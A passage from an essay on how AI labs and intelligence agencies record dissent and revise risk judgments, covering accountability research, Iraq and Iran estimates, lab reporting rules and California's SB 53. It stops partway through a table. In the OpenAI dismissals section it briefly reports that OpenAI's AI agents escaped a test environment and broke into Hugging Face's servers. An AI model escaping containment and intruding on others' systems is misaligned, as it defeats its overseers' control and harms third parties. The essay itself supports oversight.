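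The experiment is limited as evidence about revision because nobody had to change a position, the questions had no right answers, and complex thinking is not always more accurate. It also did not test when to warn people that they will be held accountable. All the accountable participants knew they would be before they took a stand, and only the order in which they thought and committed varied.

An earlier study by Tetlock, in which participants judged a murder case, gives better evidence about the warning. Accountable participants relied less on their first impressions and were more willing to change them when later evidence contradicted them. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of this research, the benefit appeared only if people knew they were accountable before they saw the evidence. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*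 reaches the same conclusion from several studies of biased judgment.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking only under special conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know the audience's views. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their conclusions. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock added that people must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

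A lab could meet some of these conditions. It could tell its evaluators, before they see any results, that they will have to explain their verdict to an outside reviewer. It could also have them write out the case for and against a crossing before anyone announces one. If the reviewer arrives only after publication, staff will probably spend the meeting defending what they published. But a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months will find Tetlock's last condition almost impossible to meet, since every report after the first follows a public commitment. The nearest substitute would be to give the evidence to people who haven't seen the previous verdict, though they may be hard to find at a small company where everyone has read the last report.

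Labs may also struggle to find reviewers whose views their staff don't already know. METR, for example, publishes its opinions. Staff who know what a reviewer thinks may adopt that view for the occasion and drop it afterwards, which Tetlock calls an "elastic-band" shift. Agreement between a lab and a reviewer whose views it knows is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### Answering for the method or the result

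A lab also has to decide what to hold its staff accountable for. A superior or reviewer can ask how they reached a judgment, which is called process accountability, or whether the judgment turned out to be right, which is called outcome accountability.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people out of losing courses of action. Judging people on the quality of their decision process instead of its results helped. So did making failure less threatening, and setting a minimum target in advance that would lead to a change of policy if the project missed it.

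In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) consider the same choice for intelligence analysts. They describe how pressure to be right can make an analyst defend a bad forecast by insisting that only the timing was wrong. People can also game the measure. At the food company H. J. Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if profits rose on the previous year, so they shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received. An analyst could similarly improve their accuracy record by forecasting more easy questions.

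But Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can become a ritual, in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous and like-minded reviewers approve each other's drafts too easily. Outcome accountability particularly helps dissenters, because someone who suffered for taking an unpopular position can point to the results later.

The wider evidence is mixed. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) reports that behavioural research finds few positive effects of outcome accountability. Yet most field studies of high-stakes testing in American schools found gains in at least some schools, grades and subjects, even though teachers narrowed the curriculum and a few cheated. Close monitoring of how people work can also strengthen the sunk-cost bias and entrench poor practices. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the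 Self-Interest Bias*, neither kind of accountability significantly improved participants' moral judgments.

The case for judging the process is stronger for published risk judgments than these results alone suggest, because the outcome is so hard to see. If a lab calls the risk of catastrophe "very low" and a year passes without one, the judgment may have been right, or the true risk may have been 5% and the lab was lucky. Reviewers can, however, check whether staff ran the tests most likely to prove them wrong. Staff who are judged on whether they ran those tests can reverse a risk judgment without admitting that they did their jobs badly. To keep the process from becoming a ritual, a lab could add some predictions that it can score within months, such as how well its next model will do on a given test.

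### What observers reward and punish

The resistance discussed so far comes from the people who made the judgment. *R* also includes what other people do to a person or company that changes its mind.

Dorison and colleagues studied this in three preregistered experiments with 3,888 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. Participants rated the executive higher on integrity if the company then finished the product (4.10) than if it cut its losses (3.77). The gap for benevolence was similar. The gap for ability was about half as large and not statistically significant, so participants seemed to treat persistence as a sign of character more than of competence.

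The second experiment put money at stake. The experimenters told participants that a partner, who was in fact fictitious, had made one of the same two choices. Participants could then send the partner any share of a small sum. The experimenters would triple the amount sent, and the partner could return some of it. On average, participants sent 60% of their money to partners who had persisted and 47% to those who had stopped.

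The third experiment asked participants to make the executive's choice themselves. Those who persisted went on to return slightly more of their partner's money (35% against 31%), so the observers' trust had some basis. But participants were no more likely to persist when they knew that someone would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalized the expected criticism so deeply that they react to it even in private. The result is still evidence against the idea that publicity alone makes people stubborn. However, the researchers excluded more than 40% of this sample for failing comprehension checks, and the estimate is compatible with a modest effect in either direction.

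Political scientists have studied a similar penalty called audience costs, the losses a leader suffers at home for making a threat or promise and then backing down. Michael Tomz (2007) presented more than a thousand American adults with a hypothetical crisis in which a country invades its neighbour, the US president does not send troops, and the invasion succeeds. Some respondents read that the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out, and 33% of them disapproved of how the president handled the crisis. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing, and 49% of them disapproved. The outcome was the same in both versions, so Tomz attributed the 16-point difference to the broken threat.

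Kertzer and Brutger argued in 2016 that this comparison combines the penalty for backing down with a second penalty, because some respondents dislike the president for having made the threat at all. Their experiments supported this. If the same is true of labs, some of the apparent punishment for changing a verdict may be punishment for having sounded too sure, which a lab can reduce by stating its uncertainty when it first publishes.

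In survey experiments by Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), respondents penalized a president much less for backing down if the president explained that new information had made intervention a bad idea. This is the most encouraging result for labs, but it doesn't fit neatly with *Staying the Course*, in which the executive who stopped also had new information, the competitor's better product, and still lost trust. The results may differ because the president gave an explanation and the executive did not. They may also differ because Levendusky and Horowitz asked about approval of a decision, while *Staying the Course* measured trust in a person, and people can think a decision was correct while trusting its maker less.

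US intelligence agencies' 2007 standards, quoted by Tetlock and Mellers, already ask that an analysis be consistent over time or else highlight what has changed and explain why. A lab could adopt this rule now. The drawback is that an honest revision is harder to justify when a lab has reinterpreted old test results than when it has new ones to cite. A lab that decides it misread the old results will be tempted to wait for a new finding or to exaggerate the importance of a minor one.

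### Do the findings carry over to AI labs?

None of these experiments involved an AI lab. Most participants were students or survey respondents who risked little or nothing by changing their minds. The staff who assess a frontier model have far more at stake, both in money and in possible harm to others. That could make them more defensive or more careful, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

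*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, found that accountable managers did not always emphasise the most accurate information and could favour whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. This meant quantitative analysis in the research department and empathy and personal judgment in the creative department. A lab's security researchers and sales staff also answer to different people, so requiring everyone to justify their position could push the two groups further apart.

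The largest survey of the field, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, is more positive about accountability. It covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and finds many desirable effects on individual decisions. It also warns that such findings do not always translate to public administration. The same caution applies to companies, which differ from laboratories at least as much as government offices do.

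The biggest gap in this evidence is that the experiments tested individuals rather than organisations. A lab's verdict passes through evaluators, executives and often lawyers. Each of them may feel less personally responsible for the verdict and so less need to defend it. But each has also signed off on it, so more people have a reason to keep it. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

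A lab's audience is also more divided than the audiences in the experiments. When Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August 2026, safety researchers and investors had reasons to react in opposite ways. A lab that holds to a "low risk" verdict also cannot count on the trust that Dorison's persistent executive earned, because the executive was mainly risking the company's own money, while a lab that is wrong puts other people in danger. Levendusky and Horowitz's result seems more likely to transfer, because regulators and researchers read explanations more closely than the general public does and are better at spotting weak ones.

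Labs also publish repeatedly, while most of the experiments involved a single decision. Frequent reports might make revision routine, so each change attracts less notice. Or a verdict might become harder to abandon each time a lab repeats it.

A lab could investigate much of this itself with few resources. It could give two groups of its evaluators the same test results, tell only one group the company's last published verdict, and compare their conclusions. If the informed group stayed closer to the old verdict, it might be deferring to sound earlier work or protecting the company's record. The lab could find out which by repeating the exercise with an earlier verdict it knew to be wrong.

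## Recording dissent in intelligence estimates

US intelligence agencies publish joint judgments about dangers they cannot observe directly. They often disagree, and since the 1950s they have had a formal way to record their disagreements in writing. Their record helps fill a gap left by the psychology experiments because it comes from organisations that make collective judgments with a great deal at stake. In the best-known case, in 2002, two agencies correctly disputed the main evidence for an Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, but the United States still went to war.

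### How an agency enters a dissent

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the U.S. intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes how the National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, produces one. After someone in the executive branch, Congress or the military requests an estimate, the council writes terms of reference, which list the questions to answer. One of the council's national intelligence officers, who each specialize in a region or subject, takes charge of the draft. Experts from every agency comment on it, and agency representatives then meet to go through the text.

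A representative who disagrees with a passage first tries to persuade the others. If that fails, the representative's agency can add a footnote giving its own view. Outside experts usually read the estimate, and the council includes a summary of their opinions. The heads of the agencies then approve the estimate, typically on the day they receive it. The process normally takes three to six months, although during the Suez crisis of 1956 the agencies drafted an estimate in about half an hour and cleared it within hours.

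A dissent cannot block an estimate. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimates board from 1952 to 1967, explained that an estimate belonged to the director of central intelligence. The agency chiefs could argue with the director or dissent in a footnote, but they "could not outvote him". The Director of National Intelligence has since taken over this role. The law calls for alternative views "whenever the Council considers appropriate", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, so the Council, which writes the estimates, has some say over which disagreements appear in them.

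Estimates also state how sure the analysts are, using both likelihood and confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true. Under the current rules, "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%. Confidence is how well supported that figure is. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%, while someone handed a strange coin might give the same figure with low confidence. In the model of Heron's threshold, likelihood is *p*, and confidence indicates how far *p* might move after the next test. A paper from the National Intelligence University points out that in 2002 the agencies used confidence levels without explaining them.

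### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

Senators asked for an estimate on Iraq in September 2002, while Congress was debating whether to authorise war, and the National Intelligence Council finished it in about three weeks. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was developing a drone probably meant to spread biological agents. Most agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. After the invasion, investigators found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones, and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme after 1991.

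The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's leading nuclear experts, thought they were for artillery rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from the presidential inquiry that reported in March 2005, explains why Energy had the better argument. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They would also have made poor centrifuges, and Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 of them to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year.

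Energy's dissent took up one parenthesis in the key judgments. The department agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme but thought the tubes were probably not part of it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) went further, in two paragraphs at the end. It accepted Energy's analysis of the tubes and thought that what the agencies had seen did not add up to "a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a full nuclear weapons programme. INR conceded that Iraq might be doing so but refused to predict when Iraq could have a bomb. In an annex on page 84, it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". The main reports turned out to rest on forged documents. Air Force intelligence dissented on the drone, which it thought was so small that it must be mainly for reconnaissance.

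The phrase "most agencies" made the nuclear case look stronger than it was. The majority on the tubes included two agencies that collect intelligence but don't weigh evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that do were the CIA, the DIA, the Department of Energy and the State Department's INR. Their positions, according to the commission, were as follows.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
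|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| INR | No | No | No |

Three of the four agencies accepted the conclusion, but neither argument for it had majority support. The agencies split evenly on the tubes, and only Energy thought the other evidence was enough. Philosophers who study collective judgment call this a discursive dilemma. The same could happen at a lab if all the reviewers agree that a model is below a threshold, but half of them base that judgment on a test that the other half reject. To detect this, the lab would have to record each reviewer's view of the main arguments as well as of the verdict.

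### What the public read

The public got a white paper instead of the estimate it was supposed to summarise. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados dates one draft of the paper to July 2002, two months before the senators asked for the estimate. Once the estimate was under way, the council's staff edited its key judgments and put them at the front of the paper.

*Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, the unclassified version of the 2002 intelligence estimate, omitted phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned opinions about Iraq's weapons into statements of fact. It also left out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about the chemical stockpile, the Air Force's dissent, and the view of the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) on when Iraq might have a bomb. It kept the dispute over the aluminum tubes, but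 attributed the view that they were for rockets to "some" specialists and did not mention that the government's own nuclear experts held it. It added a suggestion that Iraq could use biological weapons against the American homeland, which was not in the corresponding judgment in the classified text.

The officials responsible gave mundane explanations. One had told the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know which body would put its name to the paper. Others said they never revealed disputes between agencies in public documents, because Iraq might learn from them which cover stories sounded believable. The Senate committee still concluded that the paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments. Any lab that redacts a risk report for publication has to make similar edits, and the Iraq case suggests that someone who disagreed with the original should check them. In July 2003, four months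 after the invasion, the White House released excerpts from the classified estimate, including the dissents, according to the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee found that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Analysts accepted reports that fitted this presumption and attributed the lack of evidence to Iraqi deception. The WMD Commission wrote that an initially reasonable hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption", until analysts were in effect demanding proof that Iraq did not have the weapons.

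Both inquiries also described a fault they called layering, in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The estimate that Iraq had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it recent, depended partly on a belief that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons around. Analysts believed this because they took a certain type of tanker truck as a sign of such weapons. Repetition had also turned earlier assessments into a baseline, and the hurried drafters of 2002 copied much of the text from those assessments. A lab that starts each risk report from the last one could make the same mistake.

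The handling of the dissent was worse. The agencies had been arguing about the tubes since the spring of 2001, yet the director of central intelligence told the Senate committee he had not known of any disagreement until September 2002. When the CIA had the tubes tested, it did not invite the Energy Department's experts. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," an analyst said. That same month a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which would have helped settle the dispute. The agency declined because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

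Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but one of the commission's own interviews complicates that finding. The commission called Energy's position flawed because the evidence other than the tubes was too thin to show that Iraq was rebuilding anything. In the interview, Energy's representative denied any pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". This looks like an effect of the model's *C*, because Energy could foresee the penalty for disagreeing and so didn't need to be ordered to agree.

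The three-week deadline also did some harm. An INR analyst who disagreed with the judgment about the drone said the rush was probably why he had not joined the Air Force's footnote, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. The council also skipped its usual outside review. Its vice chairman said outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus". But most analysts thought more time would have changed the wording rather than the conclusions, and the committee agreed.

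### Why the dissents changed so little

The administration had committed itself in public before the dissents appeared in the estimate. Officials first spoke about the tubes in early September 2002, weeks before the agencies met to coordinate the estimate, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2003) noted that the officials spoke as if nobody disagreed. Tetlock's experiments suggest that objections do the most good before people take a stand.

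The dissents were also narrow. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons, and no agency formally disputed the claim that Iraq already had chemical and biological weapons. Even if INR had won every argument, the estimate would still have described a heavily armed Iraq, so the footnotes alone probably could not have stopped the war.

According to the National Journal (2006), President Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate in October 2002 which recorded that Energy and INR thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. A failure to deliver the dissents therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A reader who wants to act can easily dismiss a minority view under a heading that begins "most agencies". But Bob Graham, then chairman of the Senate committee, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that the dissents in the classified estimate, and their absence from the public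 version, had contributed to his vote against the war. Most voters and many legislators never saw the classified text.

For a lab, the most important weakness in this procedure is that nobody had to respond to a footnote. Energy's objection was technical and testable, but the CIA did not have to test it or reconsider when new evidence arrived. After UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the tubes were for rockets. The CIA replied that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. By March 2005 its analysts had privately accepted that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but the CIA still had not published a reassessment. The written dissents were very useful to the inquiries that later worked out what had gone wrong. They would have been more useful in 2002 if each had included a test that could settle the dispute and a date for carrying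 it out.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

The Senate committee complained that the agencies had not used any of their formal methods for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate. The WMD Commission wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but it thought they could be only part of the solution, and the research supports that view.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and two colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). In some groups, one member sincerely held the minority view. In others, a member played the role of devil's advocate, and the rest believed, depending on the group, that this member's real opinion matched the role, contradicted it or was unknown. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better ideas than groups with any kind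 of advocate. In a related study, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that real disagreement was also better than an assigned critic at keeping groups from looking only for information that supported their first choice.

An assigned critic can still be better than none. In a 1990 review of the experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation, though the experiments were short exercises with little at stake. Sincere dissent can also fail to change an estimate, as in the Iraq case, where INR and the Energy Department meant what they wrote but the majority kept its position.

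For decades, Israel's military intelligence directorate has had a small review unit that argues against the directorate's own assessments. It was created after Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise in October 1973. Before the attack, the directorate had clung to a theory that Egypt would not go to war until it had better weapons. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. Respected, experienced officers staff it, and they send their papers straight to the head of the directorate and the main decision makers. Ordinary analysts who disagree with their own department may also write a memo and send it up the hierarchy. This second channel fits Nemeth's findings better, because the people who use it believe what they are writing.

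The unit did not prevent another disaster in October 2023, when most of the directorate's analysts believed that Hamas did not want a major war. The failure shows that even well-placed critics can fail to change a belief that everyone above them shares. One failure can't show that the unit is useless, though, because we can't observe the surprises it may have prevented.

### Directive 203

In 2004, Congress responded to the September 11 attacks and the Iraq failure with a law requiring the agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis. The standards followed in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203, and the current version is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), since amended. Several of its rules seem to address problems with the Iraq estimate. Analysts have to separate evidence from assumptions, assess plausible alternative explanations,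 and tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that, if detected, would change their judgment.

The seventh standard keeps the 2007 rule that analysts must explain any change from their earlier judgments. Under the current wording, they must make clear "how new information or different reasoning" led to the new view, which includes cases where they have only reinterpreted old evidence. They must also say when a major judgment has not changed, so readers don't have to guess whether the analysts reviewed it. Regular products such as daily reports have to mention only changes.

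The directive also provides for an analytic ombudsman, whom analysts can approach in confidence if they think someone has distorted their work. They normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The ombudsman can give advice, arbitrate and open inquiries, but cannot change a judgment. One such inquiry became public in January 2021. The ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate committee that officials had delayed or altered analysis of Russian interference in US elections. He also reported that some analysts working on China had held back analysis because they disliked the administration's policies.

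There is less evidence that the directive makes judgments more accurate, and even compliance is hard to assess. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues found in 2019 that individual raters often disagreed about how well a report met the standards, although averaging several raters' scores gave fairly reliable results. A lab that adopted similar rules would need more than one person to check whether its reports followed them.

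### Reversing a judgment on Iran

The agencies had an early chance to apply the new standards in November 2007, when they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. In 2005 they had judged, also with high confidence, that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons".

New evidence prompted the change. The *New York Times* reported that in the summer of 2007 the agencies had obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officers, some of whom complained bitterly about the decision to stop. Analysts had nearly finished a more conventional estimate, but they held it back to work out whether Iran had planted the notes. They tested the hypothesis of deception and rejected it, whereas in 2002 they had treated evidence against their view as a sign of Iraqi deception.

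The director's office had recently decided not to publish key judgments as a normal practice, but it published these because, it said, the old view was already public and no longer accurate. The document explained what its confidence levels meant and compared its judgments with those of 2005 in a table. It also recorded a disagreement, as the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole weapons programme.

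The reception was hostile. Critics pointed to a footnote that defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work. This left out Iran's open enrichment of uranium, though making the fuel is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Readers who saw only the estimate's first sentence could easily conclude that the danger had passed. The Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, told senators in February 2008 that he would have presented the estimate differently. In his memoirs Bush wrote that it had tied his hands militarily, and wondered whether the agencies had been trying too hard not to repeat their mistake on Iraq.

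The main judgment has held up fairly well. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with only scattered activities afterwards. So the intelligence agencies were criticized even though their revision was broadly correct and they explained it. This is in some tension with Levendusky and Horowitz's finding that people forgive a change of course when new information explains it. But their respondents had no policy that depended on the old position, whereas the White House was using it to argue for sanctions and maintain the threat of force. The agencies also made the criticism worse by putting a crucial definition in a footnote, a mistake a lab could easily repeat when it announces that a model is below a threshold.

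### Publishing a split

The agencies reported their separate judgments on the origin of COVID-19 instead of trying to produce a majority view. In a summary published in August 2021, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection from an animal, with low confidence. The FBI favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three agencies could not decide. By June 2023 the Energy Department had moved from undecided to a laboratory origin, with low confidence. The director's office disclosed that Energy and the FBI had different reasons for their conclusion, the kind of difference that the "most agencies" formula had concealed in 2002.

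The CIA was undecided about the origin of COVID-19 until January 2025, when it announced that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. It had low confidence in this judgment and still considered both explanations plausible. Officials told reporters that the change came from re-examining existing evidence, not from new intelligence.

Publishing the split let the CIA revise its judgment without overturning a joint verdict or contradicting an earlier conclusion of its own, so *R* was close to zero. But the CIA's brief public statement did not explain what reasoning had changed, so outsiders could not judge whether the shift was sound. The timing invited suspicion, because the announcement came two days after John Ratcliffe, who had long argued for the laboratory theory, became director. Officials replied that the review had begun under the previous administration. A few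 paragraphs explaining the change, as Directive 203 asks for, would have been better evidence of whether the shift was sound than either side's account of the timing.

Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The CIA's statement appears to do that, and many headlines reported "more likely" without "low confidence". Readers may also treat a published split as a vote count, although the agencies differ in expertise and often rely on the same evidence.

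### The 2025 dismissals

These procedures depend on analysts being able to give an unwelcome answer and keep their jobs. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This undercut President Trump's stated grounds for using an eighteenth-century wartime law to deport alleged members. The council's memo also recorded that the FBI partly disagreed and thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

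According to emails published by the *New York Times*, Joe Kent, then acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for "some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The analysts kept their main conclusion. In May, days after the memo became public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees saw the dismissals as punishment for an inconvenient judgment.

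The timing does not prove the motive, but the rules could have done little in either case. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape a judgment to suit a policy, but it does not stop the director from removing the people who approved the judgment. The ombudsman reports to one of the director's deputies and protects analysts mainly by keeping their complaints confidential, which does not help officials whose names are already known. A lab's dissenting staff are in a similar position if the executives they disagree with can dismiss them.

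The procedure worked in the sense that the judgment and the FBI's partial dissent both stayed on the record. Any damage will be in later estimates and will be hard to find, because there is no dissent to record when analysts who fear for their jobs accept a conclusion that their own evidence does not support, as the Department of Energy did in 2002.

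## Disagreement inside AI labs

Employees of frontier labs have no equivalent of the footnotes in which intelligence agencies record their dissent. The labs give them ways to object, but most are for reporting a broken rule, and a risk judgment can be wrong even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Broken rules and disputed judgments

Suppose Heron's maker announces that the model has not crossed the threshold, and two engineers object. The first says colleagues skipped a test the safety framework requires. The second accepts that they ran every test properly but thinks the results show that the model did cross the threshold. An investigator can check the first complaint against the records. The second is about how to interpret the results, so the records may not settle it.

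Anthropic's rules serve the first engineer fairly well. Under version 3.4 of its policy, staff can report possible breaches by name or anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, document what it finds, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. It can choose whether to tell the public about a substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk.

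In February 2026 Anthropic revised the detailed reporting rules, adding channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This should help employees who are uneasy but not ready to accuse anyone. The whistleblower group AIWI, in an analysis that appears to cover the earlier version, pointed out that the rules apply only to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and that Anthropic had not published its rules for other misconduct.

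The second engineer has to rely on the drafting process for the risk report. Anthropic asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer see these comments before they approve the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see them afterwards. This helps because objections reach people who did not make the judgment, and the trust can request an outside review in response. At least 200 employees also see the final report without redactions, so critics among them can assess the full text.

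But the policy does not require the executives to explain why they rejected a criticism like the second engineer's, or to publish it. Anthropic also requires this step only for risk reports, although the judgment on a new model often appears first in a system card. Anthropic could publish objections, since it released its own staff's review of the 2025 pilot report on sabotage.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer helps to approve the risk judgment, interprets the policy, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thinks the officer has read a threshold too loosely may therefore end up taking the complaint to the officer. The annual outside check on Anthropic's compliance won't help, because it covers procedure and not whether the conclusions were right.

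Anthropic promises that its risk reports will be candid. An employee who disagrees with a published risk judgment could therefore report a violation if they believe executives wrote "very low" while privately thinking the risk was high, but not if they believe the executives sincerely misjudged it.

OpenAI has a formal process for some internal disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend stronger safeguards than executives want, and the executives must accept or reject the recommendation. Under the April 2025 framework, OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, employees can ask for a summary, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. This is firmer than soliciting comments because the group's advice is a required step. However, leadership appoints the group's members, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing recommendations that leadership rejected, so outsiders cannot tell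 from the framework how often executives overrule the group.

Employees outside the group can raise concerns about violations of the framework, or about how OpenAI is implementing it, through the company's general policy on raising concerns. Concerns about implementation might include a disputed verdict, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to giving a reasoned reply. The group's existence also doesn't give these employees a right to put a case to it.

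Google DeepMind gives individual dissenters even less guidance. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review its response when a model reached a warning level. It gave no procedure for an employee who thinks the company has misjudged whether a model reached that level.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

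In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

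The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, but he says talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

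In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three said they feared that how the company had talked about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

The public evidence does not show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Chan does not report that the three were disputing a particular published verdict. The case is still relevant to risk judgments, because outside reviewers depend on employees to tell them where the evidence is weak. If staff cannot tell which conversations with a reviewer could get them fired, they will probably say less, and the reviewer may mistake their caution for agreement.

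### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects lab employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for disclosing information if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

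The large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53 does not cover contractors, or employees whose jobs have nothing to do with these risks, though California's general whistleblower law still protects people who report illegal conduct. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not disclosures to journalists, other labs or outside evaluators. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak over his conversations with METR, SB 53 would probably not have protected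 those conversations.

The act also does little for an employee who disputes an honest judgment. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who thinks a risk published as "very low" should have been rated "low" therefore has no violation to report, and may struggle to show a specific and substantial danger. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

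### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has procedures for employees who disagree with its conclusions. Staff can object to a draft through the non-concurrence process. Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). The agency sends allegations of fraud or misconduct to its inspector general instead, so employees can file a DPO without accusing anyone of wrongdoing (NRC, 2023).

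The employee should normally try to settle the matter in conversation first. If that fails, they fill in a form explaining which position they dispute, what their own view is, why it matters for safety, and what could happen if the agency ignores it. They also propose alternatives and can suggest members for the review panel. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on their behalf, but the programme does not accept anonymous filings.

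The later steps each have a time goal, which the agency can extend.

| Step | What happens | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
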